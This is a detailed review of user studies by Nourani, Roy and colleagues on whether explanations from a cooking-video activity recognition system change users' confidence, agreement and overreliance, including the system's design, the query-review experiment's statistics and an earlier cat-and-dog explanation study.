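# Do explanations raise user confidence or overreliance on AI classifiers? Evidence from user studies of video activity recognition

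## What the studies ask and how they measure it

Video activity recognition is the automatic labelling of actions, objects and places in a video. Its intended uses include airport security, fire detection and the care of elderly people, which often produce more footage than anyone has time to watch. Recognisers make mistakes, so people have to decide when to trust their labels. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence have tried to help by building systems that show some of the reasons for each label.

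*Investigating the Importance of First Impressions and Explainable AI* (Nourani, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) illustrates such a system with a search through cooking videos. A user asks for videos in which someone peels an onion, and the system sorts thirty videos into ten matches and twenty non-matches. When she opens one of the matches, the screen shows the answer "yes", and bars under the video highlight the segments most relevant to that answer. Clicking on a segment brings up the three most likely combinations of action, object and place, with a confidence rating for each component. She then decides whether to believe the answer, with or without watching the segment.

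The highlight could make her more confident in several senses. She may expect the system to be right more often, feel surer that she can predict its next answer, or feel surer of her own answer about the onion. She may also become more likely to accept the system's output when it is wrong, which is a change in behavior and need not involve any feeling of confidence.

These measures can change in different directions. Suppose the highlighted segment shows a potato. Without the highlight, the user would have accepted the system's incorrect yes. With it, she looks, answers no, and becomes more confident in her answer but less confident in the system. She also concludes that the system confuses pale, round vegetables and feels ready to predict its next mistake. Her predictions may be no better, though, because one potato is weak evidence and the real cause may have been the lighting. Another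 user, who takes the mere presence of a highlight as a sign of competence and never plays the segment, would have more confidence in the system and answer incorrectly.

The main evidence comes from two experiments with cooking videos, which cover the four questions unevenly. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020) reports the query-review experiment, in which participants answered yes-or-no questions about videos, most of them with the system's answer in view. In the kitchen-policy experiment, participants used the search tool to check whether kitchen staff had followed a set of rules, and the order of the rules determined whether they saw the system's strengths or its weaknesses first. Three publications draw on this second experiment and so count as one piece of evidence: the 2020 paper with the onion example, a fuller account in *Anchoring Bias Affects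 Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), and a journal version, *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022).

| What might change | Query-review experiment | Kitchen-policy experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the system | Estimate of its overall accuracy; share of new cases in which the user expected it to be right | Estimates of its overall accuracy and of its accuracy for single components, such as carrots |
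| Confidence in predicting the system | No reported measure | A "low" or "high" rating for each prediction |
| Confidence in one's own answer to the task | No reported measure | No reported measure |
| Acceptance of wrong outputs | Inferred from agreement and errors | Inferred from wrong answers about the rules |

Neither experiment reports a measure of whether explanations make people surer of their own decisions (third row).

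### Explanations and mental models

A local explanation gives information about why a model produced one particular output, as the highlighted onion segment does. A global explanation describes how the model works in general, for instance by visualising the layers of a neural network. Global explanations could show users a system's strengths and weaknesses together, but developers often cannot produce them for complex models. Both cooking-video experiments used local explanations. Users who see only local explanations have to work out how the system behaves in general from one case after another, which is why Nourani and colleagues suspected that the order of the cases would matter.

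A user's mental model is her set of beliefs about what the system does, where it succeeds and where it fails. In the 2022 journal version, Nourani and colleagues use Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach's distinction between structural mental models, which concern how a system works inside, and functional ones, which are enough for using it. Local explanations mostly help users form functional models. Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so researchers infer it from interviews, questionnaires or what people say while they work. The video experiments relied largely on a prediction task, in which participants saw new cases and guessed what the system would answer. A weakness of this task is that if a system is nearly always right, a user who knows only that will predict most of its outputs.

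An explanation may also misrepresent the model. Nourani and colleagues distinguish explanation veracity, which is how truthfully an explanation reflects what the model computed for the output in question, from meaningfulness, which is how well it fits human logic. For example, a model might label a video "onion" because of a chopping board that often appears alongside onions. Highlighting the onion would then make sense to users but be false, whereas a truthful highlight on the board would confuse them.

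### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is behaviour. A nurse may distrust an alarm and still respond to it because the rules require it. Experimenters often infer trust from reliance. In the query-review experiment, Nourani and colleagues measured agreement, the share of cases in which the user's final answer matched the system's, and interpreted lower agreement as a sign of lower trust.

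Agreement is an imperfect measure of both. It includes matches with the system's wrong answers as well as its right ones, and a match does not show that the user relied on the system, since she may have watched the video and reached the same answer independently. If a system is right 80% of the time, a person who ignores it and makes no mistakes will still agree with it 80% of the time.

Overreliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. A rise in agreement with the system could reflect more overreliance or less underreliance, so interpreting it also requires looking at the user's errors.

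Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence or one's own checking. Psychologists distinguish two forms. In an omission error, the user misses a fault because the system gave no sign of it. For example, a search tool leaves an onion video out of its list of matches, and the user never opens that video. In a commission error, the user follows the system against the evidence, for example by recording an onion after seeing a potato in the video. Automation bias is only one explanation of overreliance. Someone who accepts a wrong answer because the picture is too blurred to check has overrelied on the system without being biased in its favour.

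### Three kinds of overconfidence

Overconfidence means being surer of a judgement than its accuracy warrants. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that psychologists had been using the word for three different things. Overestimation is thinking that one has done better than one has, as when a student believes she got five quiz questions right but got only three. Overplacement is exaggerating how well one has done compared with other people, as when the student thinks her score was the best in the class but half the class scored higher. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers typically detect it by asking people for a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the true answer, and these ranges contain it less than half the time.

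In the cooking video task, for example, a user overestimates her performance if she thinks she correctly predicted ten of the system's twelve answers but predicted only seven. She overplaces herself if she wrongly thinks she predicted the system better than most other participants did. She is overprecise if she is certain that the system detects onions between 85 and 95 percent of the time when the true figure is 60 percent.

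The most common method in this research is to ask people how sure they are of each answer. Moore and Healy show that with two-option questions this method cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. The two can be separated only if a person can show one without the other, for example by being far too certain that she did badly. That makes no sense on a two-option question, because someone certain that her answer was wrong would switch to the other option. The prediction task in the kitchen-policy experiment had this form (match or non-match, with low or high confidence). Nourani and colleagues describe the overconfidence they found there as overprecision, but their measure cannot distinguish it from overestimation.

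Moore and Healy also give a reason to expect some overestimation on any hard task. People know only roughly how well they did, so their guesses stay close to what they expected beforehand. Someone who expected to get five out of ten and got three will tend to guess a number in between. Users who predict a system poorly will therefore tend to think they did somewhat better, even if they saw no explanations. To attribute overestimation to explanations, an experimenter needs a comparison group that did the same task without them.

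In the 2022 version, Nourani and colleagues also use "overconfidence" to describe people who prefer their own gut feeling to a model's advice. That kind of overconfidence leads to underreliance, while overconfidence in the system leads to overreliance.

### Order effects and anchoring

An order effect is a difference in judgement caused only by the order in which people see the same evidence. Suppose two groups see the same good and bad outputs in opposite orders and then rate the system. If the group that saw the good outputs first gives the higher rating, early evidence weighed more, which is called primacy. If that group gives the lower rating, late evidence weighed more, which is called recency.

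The video papers use several names for primacy almost interchangeably. Nourani and colleagues wrote in 2020 that other researchers had studied it as "anchoring bias". In 2021, Nourani and colleagues used that term in their title and listed "order bias" and "first impressions" as other names for a similar bias. Anchoring originally had a narrower meaning. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) used it for numerical estimates that stay too close to a starting value. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent among subjects whose number was 10 and 45 percent among those whose number was 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

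The wheel carried no information about Africa, whereas a video recogniser's first outputs do carry information about the recogniser. Users can reasonably learn from them, and any error would lie in giving too little weight to later outputs. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's demonstrations connects the two ideas. High-school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers 1 to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 when the numbers were in descending order and 512 when they were in ascending order (the answer is 40,320). The students extrapolated from the first few multiplications, so the sequence supplied the anchor.

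Calling the effect "anchoring" also suggests a cause, while "order effect" leaves the cause open. Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, and *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006) describes people adjusting away from a starting value only until they reach a plausible one. Primacy in the use of a search tool could have a different cause, since a user disappointed by the first results may stop opening the explanations and so never see the evidence that would change her mind.

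### Reading the results

Both experiments used a between-subjects design, in which each participant took part under only one condition and the researchers compared group averages. This is almost the only way to study first impressions, because a participant can form a first impression of a system only once. However, ordinary differences between people add noise to every comparison.

The kitchen-policy experiment varied two things, order and the presence of explanations, which gives four groups. A main effect is the average difference that one factor makes across the levels of the other. An interaction is present when the effect of one factor depends on the other. Take some invented error rates:

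| | Strengths first | Weaknesses first |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 40% | 20% |
| With explanations | 30% | 30% |

Order has a main effect here, with average error rates of 35 percent for one order and 25 percent for the other. Explanations have no main effect, since the average is 30 percent with or without them, but they helped one group and harmed the other. This shows up only in the interaction, where the gap between the two orders is 20 points without explanations and zero with them. One of Nourani and colleagues' hypotheses was about an interaction of this kind, that explanations would reduce or remove the effect of order on reliance. Interactions are harder to detect than main effects because, with four equal groups, the uncertainty around the difference between the two gaps is twice the uncertainty around their average, which is the main effect of order.

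The papers report results in statistical shorthand. For example, Nourani and colleagues give the effect of order on errors as F(1, 106) = 6.55, p < 0.05, with a partial eta squared of 0.058. F compares the variation between groups with the variation among people within them, and 106 is the number of participants, 110, minus the number of groups, four. The p-value means that if order made no difference, fewer than one in twenty such experiments would produce a result at least this large. Partial eta squared measures the size of the effect as the share of variation a factor accounts for after the variation due to other factors is removed. Here it equals F / (F + 106), so order accounted for about 6 percent of the remaining variation in errors, and most of the variation between users had other sources.

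The same formula shows why a non-significant result can be weak evidence that there is no effect. With 110 people in four groups, F must reach about 3.93 before p falls below 0.05. That corresponds to a partial eta squared of about 0.036, or a gap of nearly 0.4 standard deviations between two halves of the sample. Any smaller gap in the data is non-significant, even if the effect is real. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of all repetitions would miss it. Tversky and Kahneman noted that even experienced research psychologists expect a valid hypothesis to produce a significant result with little regard for sample size, and a reader who takes a null result as disproof has the same expectation.

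A study can show that explanations make no important difference only if the interval around its estimate is narrow enough to exclude any difference large enough to matter. Nourani and colleagues report no such intervals for their null results, but they give means and standard deviations for prediction accuracy, from which a reader can calculate one.

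## The cooking-video system and its explanations

Researchers at the University of Florida and the University of Texas at Dallas built the system used in both experiments. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, partly funded the work through its explainable AI programme. *Explainable Activity Recognition in Videos* (Roy, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2019) presented the first version, which has two layers. A neural network gives each video frame a set of labels, and a probabilistic model above it corrects the labels and produces the answer to the user's question and the explanation.

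### From frames to labels

The videos come from TACoS (Textually Annotated Cooking Scenes), a public collection in which people take vegetables out of the fridge, then wash, cut and cook them. Most last about two minutes. Annotators recorded when each step began and ended, what the person did, which object they handled, and where the object came from and where it went. The team worked with 28 labels: twelve actions, seven objects, eight locations and "nothing". When someone takes a carrot out of the fridge, "take out", "carrot" and "fridge" are on and the other 25 labels are off.

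The lower layer is GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network already trained to sort photographs into about a thousand categories. The team gave it a new final layer with one output per label, so that several labels could be on at once, and trained it further on the cooking frames. The network processes each frame separately, so if a hand covers the carrot for a moment, the "carrot" label may go off and come back on.

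### Correcting the labels

The upper layer is a dynamic cutset network. It treats the lower network's labels as readings from an unreliable sensor and estimates the true labels from them. The team trained it on frames that had both the lower network's labels and the annotators' labels, so it could learn the lower network's regular mistakes, such as labeling a potato as an onion.

A basic cutset network assigns a probability to every combination of labels. It starts as a tree that branches on whether one label at a time is on or off, with a probability on each branch. At the end of each path, a small model covers the remaining labels, each of which depends directly on at most one other. The probability of a full combination is the product of the branch probabilities along its path and the probability from the small model.

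Suppose there are only three labels and the tree branches once, on "cut", which is on with probability 0.3. In the branch where "cut" is on, "cutting board" is on with probability 0.9, and "carrot" is on with probability 0.5 if "cutting board" is on. The probability that all three are on is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.135. In the other branch, "cutting board" could be much less likely, which is how the model represents that cutting and cutting boards go together. The main attraction of cutset networks is that the time needed for an exact answer grows only in proportion to the size of the network, whereas many other probabilistic models have no fast exact method.

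The team extended this basic model in two ways. Small classifiers now compute the probabilities from the lower network's output, so a reported carrot makes a true carrot more likely, by an amount that depends on how reliable such reports were in training. The labels in each frame also depend on those in the frame before. If x stands for the network's labels and y for the true ones, the probability of the true labels in a video of n frames is

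P(y₁, …, yₙ | x₁, …, xₙ) = P(y₁ | x₁) × P(y₂ | x₂, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | xₙ, yₙ₋₁)

A carrot in one frame is usually still there in the next, so the model can keep the label "carrot" while a hand hides the carrot. It can also carry a mistaken label from frame to frame.

Linking the frames reduces the model's speed advantage. Roy, Nourani and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Explainable Activity Recognition in Videos using Deep Learning and Tractable Probabilistic Models* that exact calculation over a whole video is impractical in general. The system instead draws 100 samples of what the true labels might have been, so the probabilities it displays are estimates.

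### What users saw

A query consists of an action, an object and a location, and the user can leave some of them open. For example, "Does the person cut anything?" becomes (cut, any object, any location). Before any query, the system finds the most probable combination in each frame and merges neighbouring frames with the same combination into segments. It answers yes if at least one segment matches the whole query, and no otherwise.

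Participants who received explanations saw highlighted segments, a list of the top three combinations, and a confidence rating for each component, as in the onion example. The ratings, called component scores, ran from 0 to 1 and appeared as bars. When the system answered "no", the highlights marked near misses, starting with segments that matched two of the three parts of the query. For a query about taking a knife out of a drawer, the user might see someone taking out a peeler.

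The list and the scores come from different calculations. The top of the list is the most probable explanation, meaning the single combination with the highest probability. A component score is a posterior marginal, which is the sum of the probabilities of all combinations that contain the label. In the following invented segment, with locations left out, the two disagree:

| Combination | Probability |
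|---|---|
| Cut carrot | 0.40 |
| Peel potato | 0.35 |
| Peel onion | 0.25 |

"Cut carrot" tops the list at 0.40, but "peel" has the highest score of any action because it occurs with two other vegetables, and 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. These scores are consistent, but a user who combined the action and the object with the longest bars would get "peel carrot", which has a probability of zero.

In this segment, the system's answer could also seem to contradict its own scores. *Explainable Activity Recognition in Videos: Lessons Learned* (Roy, Nourani and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the system that compares the query with the most probable combination in each segment. If this were the only segment, that version would answer no to "Does the person peel anything?" despite a score of 0.60 for "peel". In the 2019 paper, the system instead looks for frames where the probability of the queried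 activity exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would answer yes.

A label with a score of 0.60 also may not be right 60 percent of the time. The published evaluations test whether the labels are correct, but not whether the probabilities match how often the labels are correct. A user who assumes that a label with a score of 0.9 has a 90 percent chance of being right may therefore be overconfident.

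In a small user test in the 2019 paper, seven people with experience of AI each reviewed four videos, with five fixed queries per video. They found the segments very helpful for finishing quickly but had mixed opinions of the combinations and scores. Roy and colleagues also report a strong positive correlation between trust and the quality of the explanations, but this is weak evidence because the test had so few people and no group that worked without explanations. The 2021 and 2023 papers report a larger study with 80 online workers, but it is part of the query-review experiment and adds no independent evidence.

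In 2021, Roy and colleagues acknowledged that their interfaces made false positives easier to notice than false negatives. A user who opens a wrongly matched video can see the mistake, but a video the system misses easily leads to an omission error. The team also built an interface for developers, which shows error rates for each object and heat maps of the model's confidence in every label over time. In case studies, a machine-learning designer from the team used it to track down errors. Participants in the two cooking-video experiments did not see this overview.

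### How accurate the system was

The team measured accuracy with the Jaccard index, where higher is better, and the Hamming loss, where lower is better. Suppose a frame's true labels are "cut", "carrot" and "cutting board", and the system outputs "cut", "orange" and "cutting board". The Jaccard index is the number of labels in both sets divided by the number in either, here 2/4 = 0.5. The Hamming loss is the share of the 28 labels in the vocabulary that the system wrongly includes or omits. Here it omits "carrot" and includes "orange", so the loss is 2/28, or about 0.07.

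In the paper on the query-review experiment, Nourani and colleagues report a Jaccard index of 0.8608 for the network alone and 0.8687 with the upper layer. The Hamming loss falls from 0.1392 to 0.1200. The other papers give the same scores for the network but slightly different Jaccard indexes for the full system, 0.8628 in 2019 and 0.8674 in 2021 and 2023. In every version, the upper layer improves the index by less than one percentage point. When the team removed the links between frames, the index fell to 0.8559, slightly below the network alone.

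Answering a query that names an action, an object and a location requires all three labels to be right. Roy and colleagues (2021) found that the upper layer raised the share of frames with all three labels correct from 79 percent to 82 percent.

The Hamming loss and the Jaccard index are inconsistent under their usual definitions. A Hamming loss of 0.1392 would mean that almost four of the 28 labels were wrong in an average frame. In a frame with three true labels, the system would make about that many errors by missing two of them and predicting two incorrect ones, which would give a Jaccard index of only 0.2. The network's two scores also add up to exactly 1, which suggests that the team calculated at least one of them in an unusual way. The scores can still be used to compare versions of the system, but the Hamming loss is probably not the share of wrong labels.

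It is also unclear whether the scores would hold for new videos. According to Nourani and colleagues, the 9,355 test frames came from the same 17 videos as the 60,313 training frames. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so the network may have been tested on frames very similar to those it was trained on. But in 2023, Roy and colleagues wrote that they trained on 14 videos and tested on three others. Both papers report the same frame counts and network scores, so they appear to describe the same test, and at least one description must be wrong. Even if the later description is right, three videos are a small sample.

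The scores also do not cover all thirty videos in the kitchen-policy experiment. Users cannot easily fill this gap because the tool works only with pre-defined questions and videos, according to *Explainable Video Activity Search Tool*, a page from XAITK, an online toolkit for explainable AI.

The upper layer improved results more on videos of laboratory work, where the bottles and test tubes are hard to tell apart. It raised the Jaccard index from 0.6299 to 0.8308, although the team had only one test video. The small gain on the cooking videos may therefore mean that the network made few errors for the upper layer to correct.

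### Are the explanations faithful?

Roy and colleagues argue that their explanations are faithful to the model. Researchers often explain a neural network by building a simpler model that imitates it and explaining that model instead, but the two may work differently. In the cooking system, the upper layer produces both the answer and the explanation. If the user asks about peeling an onion and "peel onion" is at the top of the selected segment's list, that match is why the system answered yes.

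A "no" answer is harder to explain this way because it depends on no segment matching, and the user sees only the segments that came closest.

The larger problem is that the explanation starts from labels and cannot show where they came from. If the lower network took a chopping board for a sign of onions, as in the earlier example, the user would see an onion segment, an onion combination and a high onion score, all of which accurately reflect the upper layer. She would naturally but wrongly conclude that the system had recognised an onion. Nourani and colleagues call the system's own explanations "high veracity" in the query-review experiment, which is justified for the upper layer but not for the whole system.

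Roy and colleagues expect users to learn patterns in the network's behavior from many cases, for instance by noticing that it detects an orange only when a knife and a cutting board are in the frame. They say they did not set out to explain the network pixel by pixel, and they consider such patterns very hard to find in explanations that highlight pixels. But to notice this pattern, a user would need to see oranges without knives, which may be rare in cooking videos. The user also could not tell which layer produced it, because the upper layer learns which objects tend to appear together.

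Explanations that highlight pixels do address the lower network. In the 2023 paper, Roy and colleagues object that these methods rely on a separate procedure, which may not reflect how the network reached its decision, and that methods made for single images ignore how one frame relates to the next. They also describe GoogLeNet, already old by then, as less advanced than networks that process several frames together, and name transformers as a possible replacement. They expected the upper layer to work with any such network. A better network might make fewer mistakes about onions, but the upper layer would still receive only its labels and could not show users what those labels were based on.

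## Accurate and mismatched explanations: the query-review experiment

Users of the cooking system see the video and the explanation but not the model, so they cannot directly check whether an explanation is truthful. Nourani and colleagues designed the query-review experiment to test whether truthfulness still affects users' work. They compared the system's own explanations with explanations from other queries.

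### The task

The researchers recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and placed 40 in each of four conditions.

| Condition | System's answer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Hidden | None |
| Answer only | Shown | None |
| True explanations | Shown | The one the system produced for this query |
| Mismatched explanations | Shown | One the system produced for another query |

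All participants could play the whole video. For the mismatched condition, the researchers swapped explanations between queries and checked that none of the swapped explanations pointed to relevant footage. A participant checking whether someone peels an onion might therefore see a highlight over a scene of someone washing a carrot.

Each participant answered twenty yes-or-no queries, five about each of four videos. The system answered sixteen correctly and four incorrectly. This error rate was higher than normal because the researchers chose the queries so that every participant would see some mistakes. After each query, the screen showed the correct answer, so participants could keep track of how often the system was right. Participants who saw explanations also rated how helpful each one was.

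Everyone except the no-AI group then did the prediction task, which had twenty new queries about four new videos. Participants saw no answers, explanations or feedback. They predicted what the system would answer and whether it would be correct, and afterwards estimated its overall accuracy as a percentage.

Nourani and colleagues added two questions, such as whether the sky is dark at night, to check that participants were paying attention. They excluded people who failed these checks, as well as outliers in time and error, leaving 38 people in the no-AI group, 38 with true explanations and 40 in each of the other two groups. Excluding people for making too many errors is risky when error is also an outcome of the experiment. But the exclusions were few, and the researchers compared errors and times with rank-based tests, which limit the influence of extreme scores.

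### Errors, time and agreement

The four groups differed in both error (χ² = 28.8, p < 0.001) and time (χ² = 34.7, p < 0.001). The pairwise comparisons are below.

| Comparison | Errors | Time |
|---|---|---|
| True explanations against answer only | Fewer (p < 0.05) | Faster (p < 0.001) |
| True explanations against no AI | Fewer (p < 0.01) | Faster (p < 0.001) |
| True against mismatched explanations | Fewer (p < 0.001) | No significant difference |
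| Mismatched explanations against answer only | More (p < 0.001) | Faster (p < 0.001) |
| Mismatched explanations against no AI | More (p < 0.05) | No significant difference |
| Answer only against no AI | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Without explanations, the system's answers did not detectably help people. Anyone can see whether a person in a video is peeling an onion, and an answer that may be wrong still needs checking. Without a highlight, the user has to search the whole video to check it.

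The team later published averages for the answer-only and true-explanation groups. The error rate was 13.1 percent without explanations and 9.7 percent with them, or about 2.6 and 1.9 mistakes in twenty queries. Both groups did better than the system, which got four of the twenty wrong. The average times were 986 seconds without explanations and 517 seconds with them. These are almost certainly totals for all twenty queries, or about 49 and 26 seconds per query. The team labels them as times per query, but twenty queries at 986 seconds each would take more than five hours, and the whole session lasted between 25 and 55 minutes.

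Agreement was highest with true explanations and lowest with mismatched ones. The overall difference was significant (F = 22.67, p < 0.001), as was the difference between each pair of groups. Nourani and colleagues report 150 error degrees of freedom for this F test, although 118 people in three groups should give 115. With either number, the condition accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in agreement, which is a large effect.

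Nourani and colleagues describe agreement in the answer-only group as close to the system's 80 percent accuracy. In the averages the team published later, agreement was 74.4 percent in that group and 79.0 percent in the group with true explanations.

### Which mistakes changed

Nourani and colleagues conclude from the combination of high agreement and low error that true explanations helped participants recognise the system's errors and disagree with them. Readers can check this conclusion directly from the numbers, because every query had only two possible answers and the system made a fixed number of errors.

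Let a be the number of wrong system answers that a participant accepts, and r the number of right ones that she rejects. On a yes-or-no query, anyone who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one, so these are the only two ways to make a mistake. If e is her error rate over the twenty queries, then

20e = a + r

She agrees with the system whenever she accepts one of its sixteen right answers or one of its four wrong ones. If g is her agreement rate, then

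20g = (16 − r) + a

Adding the two equations gives a, and subtracting the second from the first gives r:

a = 10(e + g) − 8

r = 10(e − g) + 8

The number of wrong system answers a participant accepted, a, measures overreliance, and the number of right answers they rejected, r, measures underreliance. A participant who always agrees with the system has an error rate of 0.2 and an agreement rate of 1, and the formulas correctly give a = 4 and r = 0. A perfect participant has an error rate of 0 and an agreement rate of 0.8, and both counts are zero.

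The difference between the counts, a − r, equals 20g − 16, which is positive whenever agreement exceeds 80 percent. A participant above that level wrongly accepts more answers than she wrongly rejects, even if she makes few mistakes overall. For example, a participant with 5 percent error and 85 percent agreement has made one mistake, accepting a wrong answer.

For n queries and a system with accuracy p, the formulas become a = n(e + g − p)/2 and r = n(e − g + p)/2. They also hold for group averages, and applying them to the two groups with published figures gives the following results.

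| | Answer only | True explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 13.1% | 9.7% |
| Agreement | 74.4% | 79.0% |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 4 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 16 | 1.87 | 1.08 |

True explanations reduced underreliance. Participants who saw them rejected fewer of the system's right answers but accepted slightly more of its wrong ones. In the team's later tests, agreement differed significantly when the system was right (p < 0.001) but not when it was wrong (p > 0.43). Participants therefore made fewer errors only because they accepted more right answers, and there is no sign that they became better at catching the system's mistakes.

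The way the explanations work suggests a reason. When the system correctly reports that someone peels an onion, the highlight shows the user the scene, which she might have missed while skimming the video. When it mistakes a potato for an onion, the highlight shows her the potato, but she still has to notice the difference. When it overlooks an onion, it highlights other scenes that almost match, which may draw her away from the one she needs.

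The counts also understate the rate at which participants accepted wrong answers, because there were only four wrong answers and sixteen right ones. With true explanations, participants accepted about 22 percent of the wrong answers and rejected about 7 percent of the right ones. In the answer-only group, the rates were 19 and 12 percent.

The small rise in overreliance could easily be due to chance, but a larger rise is also possible. A rough 95 percent interval, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from a fall of 7 percentage points to a rise of 13. A 13-point rise would mean that explanations increased the acceptance of wrong answers from 19 percent to about 32 percent. All participants saw the same four system errors, and the result might have been different with errors that were easier or harder to spot.

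Roy and colleagues argue in their 2021 paper that the higher agreement was not simply automation bias, because performance also improved. They add that the experiment was not designed to study automation bias. This caution is justified because overall performance can improve while overreliance gets worse, if underreliance falls by more. In this experiment, average overreliance rose and average underreliance fell by more, but the rise in overreliance was too small to be evidence of a real increase.

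### Predictions and perceived accuracy

Nourani and colleagues expected true explanations to help participants predict the system and rate it as more accurate, and poor explanations to make them underestimate its accuracy. They detected none of these effects. The three groups that had seen the system's answers did not differ significantly in how accurately they predicted the system (F(2, 115) = 0.64), in the share of new queries they expected it to get right (F = 0.40), or in their direct estimates of its accuracy (F = 1.9).

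With this many participants, a difference had to account for about 5 percent of the variation to be statistically significant. The condition accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in the direct estimates, so a modest effect is still possible. Because the paper gives no group averages for these measures, readers cannot calculate how large a difference, in percentage points, the data rule out.

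The lack of a clear effect on perceived accuracy makes sense because participants received feedback after every query. All three groups saw the same record of sixteen right answers and four wrong ones, so a participant could estimate the system's accuracy by keeping a rough count, and explanations could add little to that estimate.

Explanations should have helped more with the predictions, since predicting particular answers requires some idea of what confuses the system. Nourani and colleagues suspect that participants saw too few mistakes to form that idea. Accurate explanations could still help with the current query, because a participant can follow a highlight to the right scene without knowing why the system chose it.

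Roy and colleagues (2021) conclude from their user studies that explanations bring users' perception of a system's accuracy closer to the truth when the system is accurate and the task is easy, and that explanations make an inaccurate system seem better than it is. The query-review experiment supports neither claim. It detected no effect on perceived accuracy, and it could not compare accurate systems with inaccurate ones because every group saw 80 percent accuracy.

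### Did mismatched explanations cause mistrust?

Mismatched explanations raised error and lowered agreement compared with answers alone. Both changes increase r in the formula above, so participants in this group must have rejected more right answers on average. The paper therefore correctly describes their behaviour as underreliance on the system.

Nourani and colleagues propose that senseless explanations destroyed participants' trust, so participants quickly dismissed the system's answers. They also argue that lower agreement rules out automation bias, since biased users would have agreed more. However, lower agreement does not show that overreliance fell, because overreliance depends on the sum of error and agreement, and error rose while agreement fell. If the group that saw senseless explanations had an error of 20 percent and an agreement of 70 percent, for example, its members would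 on average have rejected three right answers and accepted one wrong one, compared with 0.75 wrong answers accepted in the answer-only group. Nourani and colleagues show the group's actual averages only in graphs, which are too coarse for this calculation.

The researchers also mention the possibility that poor explanations discouraged participants and led them to rush. Copying the system's answers to save time would have raised agreement, so the data rule it out as the main cause. Guessing would fit the results better. If participants had tossed a coin on one query in five and otherwise behaved like the answer-only group, their error would have risen from 13.1 to 20.5 percent, their agreement would have fallen from 74.4 to 69.5 percent, and they would have been faster. The experiment found this pattern, and guessing would produce it without any loss of trust in the system.

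Mistrust and guessing would affect responses to the system's wrong answers differently. People who distrust the system should reject more of its answers, both right and wrong. People who guess accept about half of the wrong answers, well above the 19 percent in the answer-only group. In that group, error and agreement add up to 0.875. A higher sum in the mismatched group would favour guessing, and a lower one would favour mistrust.

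Other results give limited support to the idea that participants rushed. Participants rated mismatched explanations as less useful than true ones (F(1, 76) = 4.18, p < 0.05), but the difference accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in ratings. Anyone who studied the explanations should have found those for the wrong query much less useful. The attention checks would not have caught people who read every question but skimmed the video. Participants' estimates of the system's accuracy also show no sign of lost trust, although a moderate loss could have gone undetected.

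Participants may also have trusted the highlights too much. Suppose the system correctly says that someone peels an onion, but the highlight leads to a scene with a carrot. A participant who watches only that scene will find no onion and answer no. She finishes quickly but wrongly disagrees with the system because she overrelied on its explanation, although she may have no general doubts about the system.

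If this happened often, participants should have rejected correct answers mainly when the system answered "yes", because an irrelevant scene would give them no reason to disagree with a correct "no". Mistrust should affect both kinds of answer. Nourani and colleagues do not report results for "yes" and "no" answers separately, so we cannot tell from their paper which explanation is right. Records of which parts of the video participants watched would also help distinguish the two.

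The reason users reject right answers matters to a designer, who might remove poor explanations if the cause is mistrust, or encourage users to look beyond the highlights if the cause is that they are misplaced. Rejecting right answers does the same harm in either case, and the harm grows with the accuracy of the system. Nourani and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis from a system that is 96 percent accurate because its explanation makes no sense. In a hundred such cases, the system makes four mistakes. If poor explanations led doctors to reject just 5 percent of the correct diagnoses, they would add almost five more. Doctors may not react the way online workers judging cooking videos do.

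### Truthful explanations and meaningful ones

The mismatched explanations were untruthful, and they also made no sense as reasons for the answer, since a scene of someone washing a carrot has nothing to do with peeling an onion. Participants could notice only the second flaw. Because the explanations lacked both veracity and meaningfulness, the experiment does not show that the lack of veracity alone caused the harm.

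*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, varied meaningfulness separately. Sixty university students reviewed a fictitious system that labelled pictures as cats or dogs. The researchers chose its labels so that either 95 or 70 percent were correct, and drew its explanations by hand as red boxes on the pictures. "Strong" explanations marked features that people use to recognise an animal, such as its eyes, ears and snout. "Weak" ones marked the background or nondescript patches of fur. Fourteen people rated the boxes beforehand, and the researchers revised or dropped any that did not clearly come across as strong or weak.

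Each student reviewed forty pictures with strong explanations, weak explanations or none. The students then predicted whether the system would label each of fifty new pictures correctly, and finally estimated its accuracy as a percentage. Students who had seen weak explanations predicted that the system would be right significantly less often than those who had seen strong explanations (p < 0.01) or none (p < 0.001). Type of explanation accounted for 28.5 percent of the variation in these predictions and 13 percent of the variation in the accuracy estimates. For the estimates, only the difference between weak explanations and none was significant.

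Although the students had watched the system succeed and fail on pictures that anyone could judge, those with weak explanations expected more failures than they had seen. Students who saw strong explanations rated the system's accuracy about the same as students who saw none, so there was no evidence that strong explanations made people overconfident in the system. But each combination of accuracy and explanation had an average of only ten students, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

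No model produced the labels, so the explanations could not describe one correctly or incorrectly. The students reacted to whether the explanations made sense. The researchers point out that a real classifier might well use a patch of grass to tell cats from dogs, and a weak explanation would then correctly describe how it works.

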